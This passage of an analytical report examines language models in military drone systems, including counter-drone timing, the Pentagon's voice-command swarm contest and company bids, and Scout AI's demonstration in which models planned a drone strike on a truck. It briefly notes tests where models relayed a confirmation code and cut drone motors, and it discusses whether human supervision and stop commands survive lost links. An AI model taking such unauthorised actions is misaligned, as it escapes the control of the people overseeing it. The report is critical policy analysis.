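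| After this step (assumed duration) | Detected at 3 km | Detected at 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 100 s left | 33 s left |
| Classification (10 s) | 90 s left, drone at 2,700 m | 23 s left, drone at 700 m |
| Language model's reply (5 s) | 85 s left, drone at 2,550 m | 18 s left, drone at 550 m |
| Human decision (15 s) | 70 s left, drone at 2,100 m | 3 s left, drone at 100 m |
| Interceptor launch (5 s) | 65 s left, drone at 1,950 m | too late |

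Early detection gives the defenders enough time to use the model. An interceptor flying at 60 metres a second closes on the intruder at 90 metres a second and meets it about 22 seconds after launch, 1.3 kilometres from the base. If it misses, about 43 seconds remain for another attempt.

If the drone is detected late, it arrives before the interceptor has taken off. Without the 5 seconds the model takes to write its assessment, the interceptor would launch when the drone was 100 metres away and meet it about 67 metres from the base. That is uncomfortably close if the drone carries explosives, but waiting for the assessment would remove the defenders' only chance to intercept it.

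The drone flies another 30 metres during each second of delay, so it covers 1.2 kilometres while a model reasons for 40 seconds before answering. Reading a 60-word summary at about four words a second takes another 15 seconds, during which the drone covers 450 metres. An operator can take in the dot and the yes-or-no question in Anduril's demonstration much faster.

Language models keep getting faster, and the TypeFly system mentioned earlier already wrote short drone programs in under half a second. A delay also matters only if somebody has to wait for the reply. If the model writes its assessment while the operator is already looking at the camera picture, it causes no delay, provided the operator feels free to act without reading it. The time budget therefore doesn't rule out using a language model in the last minute, but the model would have to contribute something useful. Once a classifier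 has labelled the object a drone and the track shows it heading for the base, a sentence that repeats both facts is of little help.

Where a model runs also limits its use. Under the 2026 Pentagon agreement, OpenAI's models run only in the cloud and not on edge devices, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*. A large base with a good connection can work within that limit, but a platoon on the move may lose its link just as an attack starts. The platoon could instead use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run offline, but only one that its own computer could run. CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025) notes strong interest in OpenAI's open-weight models among the armed forces and their contractors.

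Better sensors would help more than a better model. Detecting the drone at 2 kilometres instead of 1 gives the defenders another 33 seconds, which is longer than the classification, the model's reply and the human decision take together. At Falcon Peak, Northern Command spokesperson Becky Farmer said that by the time a person sees a small drone with the naked eye, "it might be too late to do anything about it."

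The human decision is the slowest step in the table, and the total delay grows with the number of drones. At 15 seconds each, one operator could decide on at most six drones in 100 seconds, even if they did nothing else. This limit supports Anduril's argument that swarms can strike "before human decision loops close". A commander can respond by letting one approval cover several interceptors, or by letting the system fire under supervision. US policy on autonomous weapons already exempts some defences against very fast attacks from its usual senior review. A language model doesn't relieve the pressure on the operator if the operator also has to read its text, and it is no longer an adviser if it decides in the operator's place.

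### Work that can wait

The time limit mostly disappears once the drone has gone, and by most accounts the counter-drone work done at that stage is badly organised. Vincent (2026), in *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge*, reported that American troops on recent deployments recorded drone sightings in a spreadsheet and made a new briefing slide from it each day. Under an earlier arrangement at Air Mobility Command, someone plotted detections on a map and sent them to an agency, which took two months to return a PowerPoint presentation that was by then out of date. A language model that took a minute to write the same summary would be a large improvement.

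These details come from Cory Siskind, the chief executive of Base Operations, which has a commercial interest in the software. The Air Force has extended the company's contract by up to $2 million to develop the software, which compares incidents across bases and flags those that deserve a closer look. The command wants help sorting intruders into the "careless, clueless, or criminal". The software uses position data and flight patterns to find similar flights, and gives reasons for each recommendation. Vincent calls it artificial intelligence but doesn't specify a language model. Ordinary statistical methods are well suited to matching flight paths. A language model would be more useful for handling related written material, such as guards' reports, and for explaining a match to a commander in plain words.

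Buying equipment is slower still. JIATF-401 has used AI agents to inform its purchasing plans since the September exercise, as Vincent (2026) reported in *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401’s procurement plans after Falcon Peak*. Such an agent is typically a language model that works through a task in several steps. For purchasing, it can run overnight, and officials can check its work before they spend any money.

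A language model could also help before an attack. A base receives notices of permitted flights, messages from the police and changes to its orders, all in prose. A model could turn these into a list of expected aircraft for an officer to check in the morning. When a drone appears in the afternoon, fast conventional software can compare it with the list without waiting for the model. A language model is also well suited to grouping a night's alerts for the next shift, but a simple calculation of arrival times is better for ranking six drones that are already on their way.

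Extra time doesn't make a model accurate. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to language models in military targeting mainly because they make things up, and says their accuracy is often about 50%. That figure isn't for a specific counter-drone task, and summarising a log is easier than choosing a target. But a summary that leaves out one of three visits by the same drone could lead a commander to mistake a reconnaissance campaign for a hobbyist's error. An officer with an hour to spare can check the summary against the log, which an operator with 18 seconds doesn't have time to do.

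### Is defence against drones a separate use?

OpenAI's executives relied on the idea that a company can help shoot down drones without helping to attack people. The idea has some merit. A drone has nobody aboard, so a correct interception kills no one in the air, and the people it protects may be asleep in a barracks. Some of the equipment also has little use except against drones. A radar tuned to small, slow objects would be poorly suited to choosing buildings to bomb, and a model trained on its readings wouldn't get much better at that task either.

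The software around the radar is less specialised. In Anduril's demonstration, the first possible threat the system marked was a truck with at least one person in it. Lattice had the truck's position and sent a drone to follow it. Detecting, tracking and identifying a truck is much the same as doing so for a drone, and what happens to the truck afterwards depends on which effectors are connected and what the operator may do with them. McKay reported in *Anduril Announces Lattice for Mission Autonomy* that the company also sells a version of Lattice with which one person can run many autonomous vehicles in several domains. The Decoder pointed out in its report on the staff protest that Anduril also develops drones that can carry out lethal attacks.

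The data is also put to more than one use. Two days after the OpenAI announcement, Anduril and Palantir said the military would be able to use Lattice with Maven, a Pentagon system that helps soldiers identify and choose targets. They also planned to compile data collected in Lattice, some of it highly classified, to train AI models. *We saw a demo of the new AI system* noted that such data would greatly help the models Anduril was building with OpenAI. An Anduril spokesperson said the data-sharing network only surfaces information and does not recommend actions. That may well be true, but the people who receive the information can use it to attack as easily as to defend.

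A slow model takes too long to use in the last few seconds of an engagement, whether the weapon is defending a base or attacking one, so keeping a language model out of those seconds doesn't make its use defensive. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, drones of the kind flown in Ukraine use a small vision model on a cheap onboard computer to judge whether something is a target, while other work happens in the cloud. A large model could help prepare an attack without taking part in the firing.

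"Defensive" also describes a single engagement better than it describes a war. The Army wants its counter-drone software to support "a platoon leader on the move", in the words of its chief technology officer, Alex Miller. A platoon that can destroy the enemy's surveillance drones is safer, but also freer to advance. At home, a defence that goes wrong can hurt the people it is meant to protect, because a jammed or broken drone may fall on them. American agencies signed an agreement in November 2026 on stopping unauthorised drones without endangering civilians (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*).

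The claim that drone defence is separable is therefore true of some installations but not of the technology as a whole. An engineer could make it true of a given base by giving the language model only the tracks of small drones and report-writing tools, and by keeping the data out of training for other systems. Because these restrictions concern connections and data, the customer could later reverse them without changing the model. Neither OpenAI nor Anduril appears to have published which of these restrictions, if any, their partnership included.

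## What role did AI companies seek in the Pentagon's contest for voice-commanded drone fleets?

OpenAI's work with Anduril had a defensive purpose, at least officially, but the next drone project that reporters linked to the company did not. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a contest worth up to $100 million for software that would let one person direct a mixed fleet of drones by voice. Michael Dodd, a senior official, said at the launch that the software would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness of these systems". Several of the best-known AI companies still wanted to take part. People familiar with the bids that included OpenAI said its technology would only turn spoken orders into digital instructions, a justification based on the model's task and no longer on the drones' purpose.

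### What the Pentagon asked for

The Defense Innovation Unit ran the contest with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new body under US Special Operations Command. DAWG had inherited Replicator, an earlier effort to buy thousands of small autonomous drones quickly. Replicator missed a key delivery goal, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*. The military was short of drones, and American commanders also can't spare the troops to operate them one at a time, as Ukrainian units do.

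The Defense Innovation Unit's launch announcement of 13 January, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), describes the missing piece as an orchestrator that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into actions by vehicles of any make. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, DAWG's director, wanted people to command in plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", instead of clicking through menus. NextGen Defense reported that companies had to supply only software, which had to work with the military's existing vehicles after minimal changes.

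Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes two sample orders from the guidance for applicants. One is "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", and the other tells the vehicles to stay where they are, "conserve battery, and wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Strachan's *Team Players*, an essay on commanding uncrewed vessels in ordinary language, gives another example: "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure." These orders differ greatly in how much they leave for the software to work out.

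Breaking Defense judged voice control probably the hardest part of the project, because voice systems still lagged behind text-based ones and battlefields are loud. But a keyboard is a poor substitute, because troops in combat want their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings.

The orchestrator also had to work with intermittent communications, and the guidance warned that it might eventually have to run on the edge, without the cloud. To prevent "false assumptions of control", the display had to show accurately which vehicles were in contact and what they were doing by themselves. Otherwise, an operator might see five boats on a map and assume that they would stop on command, even though jamming had cut the link several minutes earlier. The operator would still have the authority to stop the boats but could not do so until the link returned.

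Companies had 12 days to apply, and those selected had to be ready to start testing within 10 days of being notified. The contest was divided into "sprints" of increasing difficulty. A company could enter only before the first sprint and was eliminated if it failed to complete one. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, promised successful companies immediate follow-on contracts to field their software at scale. A company that joined for the harmless early sprints was therefore also competing to supply whatever the later ones produced.

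*Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, a Bloomberg article republished by NDTV, reported that the contest had five phases. The first involved only software, and live vehicles came later. For the later phases, the Pentagon's description of the task called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and ultimately "launch to termination". Neither phrase appears in the announcement of the contest.

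### What the companies offered

Nearly everything known about the entrants comes from Bloomberg, which relied heavily on anonymous sources. The evidence is better for some companies than others.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported in February that the Pentagon had selected two defence technology companies with OpenAI as their partner. Two unnamed people said that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have targeting authority. Bloomberg also reviewed the submission for one of the two bids, led by Applied Intuition, a contractor that makes autonomous vehicles. The submission placed OpenAI's technology in "mission control", where it would help turn voice commands into digital instructions. An OpenAI spokesperson said that any support would stay within the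 company's usage policies.

OpenAI did not submit its own bid, according to StartupTalky's *OpenAI Selected for Voice-Control Technology in US Drone Swarm Challenge*. It would supply only the open version of its model and help install it, and had not yet settled its agreements with the two contractors. An open model suits the contest, which may require the software to run without a cloud. But it gives OpenAI less control than its later agreement for classified cloud systems, because the company can't monitor or switch off a copy on someone else's computer, and might never find out if the contractor gave that copy more tools than the bid described.

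SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, reportedly took on much more. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported their entry, again citing unnamed sources, and DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge* (2026) relayed that they expected to work on the whole project. Reuters could not independently verify the entry, and neither company immediately replied to its questions (Singh, *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*). Elon Musk, who runs both companies, signed an open letter in 2015 warning of the dangers of autonomous weapons.

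The Musk companies could work on the whole project without using Grok for every part. SpaceX has long experience with conventional control software, and could use such software to steer the vehicles while Grok handled the speech. The reports don't specify how the work would be divided, but they suggest that the Musk companies, unlike OpenAI, had not ruled out the later stages.

Anthropic also applied, while it was arguing with the Pentagon over its limits on military use of its models. One unnamed person told Bloomberg that, under the proposal, Claude would turn a commander's intent into instructions for the drones and coordinate the fleet. The proposal excluded autonomous targeting and weapons decisions. The company also proposed a joint research programme with the Pentagon on developing and evaluating autonomous weapons safely. The Pentagon did not select the bid, for reasons Bloomberg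 could not establish, and Anthropic declined to comment.

Anthropic's bid, as this person described it, gave the model more to do than OpenAI's did, because Claude would help plan the fleet's actions as well as translate commands. The same source said Anthropic did not think the work would cross its red line against fully autonomous weapons, because a human could still monitor the system and stop it if necessary. Under that arrangement, a human would supervise the fleet without having to approve each act. Stopping the fleet would also depend on the radio link, which the guidance told applicants to expect to fail. Anthropic's reasoning would hold up better if drones that lost contact were designed to hold fire and return, but letting them finish an attack would undermine it. It is not clear from the reporting on the bid which design Anthropic proposed.

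Google advanced further in the contest than Anthropic but then withdrew. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that Google's submission was among the successful ones, but that the company told the government on 11 February that it would not continue. According to records Bloomberg reviewed, the decision followed an internal ethics review, while Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing". Several employees who had worked on the entry were disappointed.

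A Google Public Sector spokesperson gave Bloomberg a third account, which UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest* reprinted. The spokesperson said that after reviewing the project, Google had "decided not to pursue a bid" in order to concentrate on work where its models were most effective. This is hard to reconcile with the unnamed sources' account that Google had already submitted a successful bid. The spokesperson did not address questions about an ethics review. The records, as reported, show that a review preceded the withdrawal, but not what the reviewers recommended. Google could have had both ethical doubts and too few engineers. It continued to do military work. By late April it had amended its Pentagon contract to provide access to its models, which a spokesperson contrasted with developing special models for the military.

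Palantir was another of the companies picked, according to the same report, which gives no details of its entry.

### The wish to keep generative AI to translation

OpenAI's reported limit matched the view of some people around the contest, who thought it critical that generative AI only translate commands and not control how the drones behaved. They worried about language models' errors and about software turning speech into operational decisions without a human check.

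It is unclear who these people were. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* calls them several defence officials. DroneDJ, summarising the same Bloomberg reporting, attributes the view to several people familiar with the contest, who could equally be contractors. If they were officials, they were giving their opinion privately. The launch announcement sets no such limit on generative AI, though in it Donovan said the human must always understand "what the system is doing and why".

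Official policy was moving in the other direction. The Pentagon's AI strategy of the same month called for AI agents across military work. One of its main projects was Agent Network, which the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* presents as a way to change how the armed forces manage battles and choose targets. An official could consistently want agents to help a headquarters plan and still want them kept away from drones in flight, but the strategy contained no rule that language models should only translate.

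### What does a translator decide?

Calling the model a translator implies that the order is already complete and only its form has to change. That is nearly true of "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left". Echelon left is a standard diagonal formation in which each boat travels behind and to the left of the one in front. The order identifies the boats and the formation, and fixed defaults can supply the spacing and speed. If the boats go to the wrong side, the commander will see it on the map.

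An order like this hardly needs a language model. Strachan describes an earlier US Army system, the Joint Understanding and Dialogue Interface, that used statistical classifiers to match what soldiers said to known types of request. Primordial Labs, an American company, already sells a voice interface for drones and says it has tested the product in the field with Army special operators.

The order about Line Bravo leaves far more open. It doesn't define a threat, which could be any approaching vessel, only an armed one, or only one that matches a list. The drones must watch the line, which takes power, but also save their batteries. If a threat crosses, the order tells them only to stop waiting, not whether to report the intruder, follow it, block its way or attack it. A human subordinate would fill this gap from the morning's briefing and the rules of engagement, which state when a force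 may fire. A language model has that context only if the scaffolding supplies it, and may still apply it wrongly.

The order to shadow a vessel has a different weakness, because its two instructions can conflict. If the vessel's radar can detect the drone from more than 20 kilometres away, the drone can't both keep the ordered distance and stay hidden. A commander might want it to drop back to preserve surprise, or to stay so as not to lose the vessel. Whoever or whatever makes that choice is setting a priority, and Donovan listed priorities among the things that a commander's own words should express.

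Strachan says that vehicles need precise tasks, but language models tend to fill gaps and make assumptions, and a slight change of phrasing can alter the meaning. He concludes that people must delegate authority explicitly, keep it within limits and be able to reverse it, and that the orchestrator should never infer that authority has been delegated. On this view, if an order doesn't say what to do at Line Bravo, the orchestrator can't treat the omission as permission to attack.

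A good interface would respond to most vague orders by asking a question, as ChatGPT did in the Microsoft experiment described earlier when it didn't know which wind turbine the user meant. But a question takes time and needs a working link. Breaking Defense read the guidance as requiring an orchestrator that could adapt its plan to new information without stopping to ask for fresh instructions. So when the situation is changing and the commander is out of reach, the software may have to manage without an answer, even though a question would be most valuable then.

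Designers can settle some of these matters in advance. AI Spectrum India reported that the Defense Innovation Unit's requirements included converting speech into a universal command format, selecting suitable actions from "platform playbooks", and keeping robust logs. A playbook presumably lists what each type of vehicle is able and allowed to do, so the model would be unable to invent other manoeuvres. If the boats' playbook contains only following, reporting and returning, misreading the Line Bravo order can't produce an attack. But the model still chooses among the listed actions. If they include an attack, its reading of "threat" and its choice of action could together start one, unless something else prevents it.

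One could reasonably object that people have always had to interpret orders, and that nobody thinks a staff officer who writes up a general's instructions chose the target. The general remains responsible, and militaries catch many misunderstandings by having the receiver read the order back. This could also work with a model if it reads back its interpretation, because a transcript of the commander's own words would look correct even if the model had misunderstood them. A message that the boats will "follow, and not fire on, any vessel that crosses the line" shows the commander which gaps the model has filled, and how.

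The comparison is imperfect because a staff officer knows the general and can be disciplined for a reckless guess. A staff officer also handles one order at a time, at human speed, whereas the contest was meant to let one person direct many vehicles quickly. Donovan wanted "increased speed and tempo", but every read-back adds a few seconds.

### Orders about targets

The first phase of the contest involves no vehicles, so a misinterpreted order does no harm. The component that interprets orders matters more as the contest proceeds, even if nobody changes it.

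"Target-related awareness and sharing" suggests that the drones exchange information about possible targets. A commander could then refer to what the drones have found. Suppose the commander sees a convoy near a bridge and says, "Hit the second truck from the bridge." The command-and-control software holds a numbered track for each truck, and the model has to convert the spoken description into one of those numbers. If it counts from the wrong end of the convoy, it will give the wrong truck's number.

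This invented case stays within all three limits that the unnamed sources attributed to OpenAI. The commander still has the targeting authority, another company has integrated the weapon, and other software flies the drone. The drone still attacks the wrong truck. Denying a model the authority to choose targets is therefore not enough to keep it from affecting which target a weapon hits.

Two measures could strengthen the separation. The contract could bar the model from converting descriptions into tracks, so that the commander has to touch the truck on a screen, a kind of input the contest explicitly allowed. Or the system could display a picture of the selected truck and require a person to authorise weapon release through a channel that the model can't use. The separate channel matters because, in the DroneServer tests described earlier, some models that had received a confirmation code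 repeated it and cut the motors. Either measure would make "translation only" a property of the whole system. The public descriptions of the bids don't show whether they included such a measure.

Strachan opens his essay with a fictional scene that lacks this separation. A watch officer tells a group of underwater drones to investigate a contact. The drones send back pictures, the officer recognises an enemy vehicle, and an AI confirms the identification with a 98 per cent match. The officer then speaks the order to strike, followed by an authorisation code, and one of the drones arms its warhead and destroys the contact. The officer makes each decision carefully, but the request to investigate, the order to strike and the authorisation code are all spoken to the same system. A language model that translated all three would therefore also relay the signal for weapon release.

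The phrase "launch to termination" is ambiguous, but it could describe something close to that scene. "Termination" might mean the end of the flight or the destruction of a target. The Decoder took the later phases to include target acquisition and ultimately engagement, which is reasonable because Dodd spoke of lethality. Even if the phrase only means the whole flight, the orchestrator would still have to handle orders at every stage of a drone's mission, and an expendable attack drone's mission normally ends with the attack.

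A model that only translates spoken commands is still safer than one that looks for targets by itself. It acts only when somebody speaks, and its mistakes are limited to misinterpreting an order that a person gave. It therefore has fewer chances to cause harm, but its work is still part of using the weapon.

### Swarm Forge

In January 2026, the Pentagon showed that one person could direct an armed swarm without the voice-command technology the contest sought. The demonstration, at Camp Blanding in Florida, was the first experiment of a project called Swarm Forge. An official told DefenseScoop (2026) that one operator had commanded three types of small attack drone to strike targets almost simultaneously. The drones all carried live payloads and shared a common communication system. The official called it the first "kinetic" drone swarm on American soil, meaning the first to strike with real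 weapons. Breaking Defense dates the experiment to 8 January, five days before the contest opened. Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, gives 13 January, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*.

The official video shows a leader drone and three expendable ones hitting three mock tanks within seconds. Its narrator says the leader "will identify what needs to be hit" and the others will then attack, which sounds as if a machine chooses the targets. But Auterion told Breaking Defense that in this experiment a human operator designated the targets and left the details to the software. In its own account, Auterion adds that the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the lethal effects. The narrator may have been describing what the Pentagon hopes for later. Auterion knows its own software best, but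 it also had a commercial reason to stress the human's part. Three successful strikes on mock tanks in a prepared demonstration are little evidence of how the software would cope with jamming, decoys or civilians.

Auterion's swarm engine, a conventional autonomy program that handled tasks such as navigation, coordinated the attack. The step from one pilot per drone to one operator for several therefore did not require a chatbot. The Orchestrator contest would add a way for operators without special training to state the task in words, for vehicles from many makers.

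That addition changes the step at which the human in Florida exercised control. An operator who marks a tank on a screen has picked out one particular object, so the software has nothing to interpret. If the operator instead asks for "the tank nearest the tree line", the model has to find the object that fits the description. The flight and the strike could be identical in both cases. Speaking is faster and leaves the operator's hands free, but the operator then depends on the model to interpret the description correctly.

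### The official status in November 2026

The six-month contest was due to end in the summer. By then the Pentagon had reorganised the offices that ran it. In a memorandum of 29 June, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth placed DAWG under a new manager for all uncrewed systems, whose remit includes swarming software. The manager sets safety certification standards for these programmes and may, within the law, halt the fielding of any system. The manager therefore has the power to require a separate channel for weapon release, or to refuse a product that lacks one.

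On 19 November the Pentagon announced that it had "advanced" the Orchestrator programme. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reported the statement, in which Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who works for the new manager, said the software "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations" and reduces the operator's workload. The Pentagon didn't name the competing companies or give test scores in the statement. It also didn't say how many of the five phases were complete, or whether any entrant had used a language model to pass on an order to attack. It said it would publish the results when the challenge was complete but gave no date, and it appears to have made no further announcement by early December.

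## Have language models already been connected to weapons?

Language models have been connected to weapons in at least one test. In February 2026, an American start-up published a video in which language models directed an attack and an explosive drone destroyed a truck. A few weeks earlier, a conventional program had coordinated the armed drones in the Swarm Forge experiment. Most of the other cases that journalists and researchers have reported, from China to Ukraine, involved either no weapon or no language model.

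### The attack on a truck

Colby Adcock and Collin Otis founded the start-up, Scout AI, in 2024 to build AI for uncrewed military vehicles. They named their software the Fury Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, which is close to the title of the Pentagon contest that had opened five weeks before the video appeared. WIRED reported on the test in central California, and TechSpot summarised WIRED's report. At the time, Scout AI had four Defense Department contracts and was competing for another, to control a swarm of drones.

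The order was to destroy a blue truck 500 metres east of an airfield and send confirmation. A model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and divided the work among smaller models of about 10 billion parameters, which ran on an off-road vehicle and on the drones. Each smaller model acted as a separate agent and gave commands to the software that drove or flew its machine. Within minutes the vehicle had reached its waypoint and released the drones, which headed for the unarmed truck. One drone set off an explosive charge as it struck the truck.

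NextGen Defense, describing the company's footage, adds that a second drone kept watch and then produced a report. It mentions several ground vehicles, whereas the press release of 18 February (Scout AI, 2026) mentions one.

The large model did the planning, and the smaller ones ran onboard as controllers, leaving balance and steering to existing software. According to the release, Fury gives each vehicle its task in ordinary language, which a smaller model then has to interpret. The planner can misinterpret the commander's order, and the smaller model can also misinterpret the planner's instructions. A commander who checks the plan can catch only the first kind of error.

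### What did the human approve?

According to Scout AI's release, Fury wrote a plan, submitted it to the commander, and began only after the commander approved it. TechSpot, summarizing WIRED's account, reports that the system destroyed the truck "without real-time human intervention" after the drone received "computational clearance" to detonate. The two accounts can both be true, because the commander could have approved the plan and then done nothing more.

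The release doesn't mention an explosion. It goes from an aircraft identifying the target vehicle, through "follow-on actions" that Fury arranges by itself, to a damage assessment. It also says Fury enforces "operational authorities", which could include a rule that a person must clear each strike, but it describes no such clearance. A company that wanted to stress human control would probably have mentioned a second approval if there had been one. By April, when Scout AI announced the $100 million investment covered in Intelligence Community News' *Scout AI raises $100M Series A funding*, the company was presenting the mission as autonomous from end to end.

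The release claims that Fury kept a human operator "in the loop for supervision", but "in the loop" is the usual term for approval, not supervision. The public accounts are more consistent with supervision than approval, at least for the last part of the attack.

The commander also approved the plan before the drones had found anything. The plan was to destroy whatever matched "blue truck, 500 metres east of the airfield", and the software then selected the object. This hardly matters on a test range with one truck, but with two blue trucks on a road, the commander would have approved an attack without knowing which one the drone would hit.

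In an American test on 15 October 2026, four experimental ground vehicles from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, searched for targets at Fort Knox, Kentucky, with the help of satellite images. The operator could review what the vehicles had found and then decide whether to launch an explosive drone, according to Campbell and Slayton (2026) in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets*. The strike was simulated. Because the human decision came after the search, the operator could see a target before deciding whether to strike it, but could still misidentify it.

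### Which models did Scout AI use, and did it change them?

Adcock told WIRED that Scout AI starts with foundation models from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. These are general-purpose models of the kind behind chatbots. Scout AI retrains them to plan missions and recognise what is in camera images, producing what Adcock calls "a warfighter". Retraining changes a model's weights, so Scout AI did more than add scaffolding to a chatbot. Neither the release nor TechSpot's summary names the original models.

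Other evidence suggests that Scout AI retrained its models. Flaherty reports in *Swarm control* that the company stores video and vehicle data from its field tests together with engineers' spoken notes, and Otis said that this shortened its cycle of "data collection, training and testing". Flaherty also explains that developers generally make vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements, by retraining a model that handles images and text. Scout AI almost certainly did this for the models on its vehicles. It is less clear how much the company changed the large planner, since a general-purpose model can plan a mission without retraining if it has suitable tools and instructions.

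Scout AI ran the smaller models on the vehicles themselves. A customer can't do that with a model it only reaches over the internet, so the company must have had its own copy of the weights, most likely from an open-weight model. TechSpot warns that foundation models linked to weapons may be "stripped of built-in constraints", but it doesn't show that Scout AI removed any.

The planner apparently needs no retraining to work with a new vehicle. According to the release, Fury reads the vehicle's documentation and a description of its tools, then writes structured instructions for the software already on board. The research systems described earlier used much the same method for unarmed quadcopters. Scout AI seems to have changed the model's weights to improve its judgement about missions and images, and to have used scaffolding to connect it to vehicles.

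### What can one demonstration show?

Some details of the test are uncertain, but given an order in plain language, models descended from chatbot technology planned and directed an attack in which a drone blew up a truck. This one success is enough to show that language models can be fast and coherent enough to play some part in a strike.

But a single success is even weaker evidence of a high success rate than Lattice's four hits at Yuma. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, it rules out only success rates below 5 per cent. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a hundred missions, a tester would need about 300 successes in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

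These figures assume that the company publishes its first attempt, but companies rarely do. Scout AI chose which run to release and hasn't said how many others there were. A system that failed half the time would have about a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one good video in five attempts (1 − 0.5⁵). Scout AI promises in the release that the video contains no scripted control, computer-generated images or manual operation, which rules out some kinds of fakery but not the choice of a successful run from among failures.

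The conditions were also easy. The target was an unarmed truck at a location given in the order, and none of the accounts mentions decoys, jamming, bystanders or a second vehicle of the same colour. The company says that Fury works with poor communications, but the accounts don't describe anyone cutting the link. They also don't describe anyone trying to stop the attack halfway, so the test provides no evidence that the supervisor could have.

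Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania and former Pentagon official, told WIRED that the United States has to use AI in defence to stay competitive. He also said that it is hard to verify that such models are reliable and secure, and pointed to ordinary AI agents that failed at online shopping. That comparison will date quickly as agents improve, but verification will remain difficult for longer because a model that accepts any order in any words can't be tested on all of them. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* jokes about drones that invent a plan and insist on carrying it out while their commander "bellows for them to stop". A test with a working stop command would have addressed that concern.

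Otis replies that the software operates under defined rules of engagement, and Scout AI says its safeguards follow American military protocols and the Geneva Conventions. The company appears to have published no tests of those safeguards. In February, it estimated that Fury needed at least another year of development to be ready to deploy.

### Most "AI drones" run image recognition

Most weapons that news reports call "AI drones" contain no language model. Their AI is usually an image-recognition model, trained on labelled pictures to mark objects such as tanks in a camera frame. Conventional guidance software then steers the drone towards the marked spot. The model can find the kinds of object it was trained on, but it can't process verbal instructions, so a commander can't tell it to ignore a tank and wait by a bridge. It is also small enough to run on the drone, so it doesn't depend on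 a radio link.

The best-known example of AI in combat, on Ukrainian drones, is automatic target recognition rather than a language model. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes software that spots and identifies equipment and locks on to it, which relieves crews who are tired, under stress or unevenly trained. The process ends in weapon release, and the technology descends from the target-recognition programs of the 1970s.

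Software for swarms can cause the same confusion, because it also lets a small crew direct several aircraft. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones* describes software made by Swarmer that Ukrainian forces use to run a reconnaissance drone and two bombers together. The company designed it for up to 690 drones and has successfully tested it with 25. An operator sets the zone where the swarm looks for enemy positions, and people define targets and authorise force through an interface. An "AI engine" manages the swarm's behaviour. Because the crew works through an interface made for the purpose, the system doesn't need a model that understands language.

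Headlines about machines that choose their own targets also don't show whether language models have been connected to weapons. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports on a Swedish drone that did so with the help of a map that a human had drawn, but its autonomy doesn't reveal what kind of model it has. The Phalanx gun has selected and fired on missiles since 1980 without a language model. Conversely, a chatbot that summarises reports for a general uses a language model but has no autonomy.

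Ukraine may well use language models too, in work less directly connected to drones. In June 2026 Reuters' *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026) listed the existing uses of AI there as flying drones at targets, helping to plan combat operations and analysing data on Russian missile attacks. Flying drones at targets is usually done with image recognition. Language models are well suited to planning, but conventional software has helped with it for decades, and the report doesn't specify the type of model. Even a language model would have a much less direct connection to a weapon than Fury's if an officer read its plans and turned them into orders.

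Russia is even harder to judge. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* covers Russian and Ukrainian efforts together. The abilities it attributes to AI include identifying targets, adjusting a drone's flight path and managing swarms, none of which depends on a language model. It stresses that these abilities require new algorithms, computing power and long testing. No public Russian case appears to be as well documented as Scout AI's, but Russian forces have good reason to keep such a project secret, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence that none exists.

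### The partnership between Helsing and Mistral

Europe's clearest attempt to connect language models to weapons is a partnership between Helsing, a defence company that makes strike drones, and Mistral, a French developer of language models. In February 2025, Helsing (2025) announced that the two would jointly develop vision-language-action models. It said these would let "defence platforms" understand their surroundings and communicate naturally with operators, and would make decisions in complex situations faster and more reliable. Such a model on a strike drone would be much closer to weapon release than a chatbot in a headquarters.

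The companies did not name a drone or any other product that would carry the models. More than a year later, Mistral AI's *Helsing develops next-generation AI systems for European defense* (2026) restated the aims and reported no result. The partnership therefore counts as an announced research programme, as does Mistral's May agreement with Airbus (2026). That agreement covers military aerospace "from initial design to on-board capabilities", which could include almost anything from designing parts to flying aircraft.

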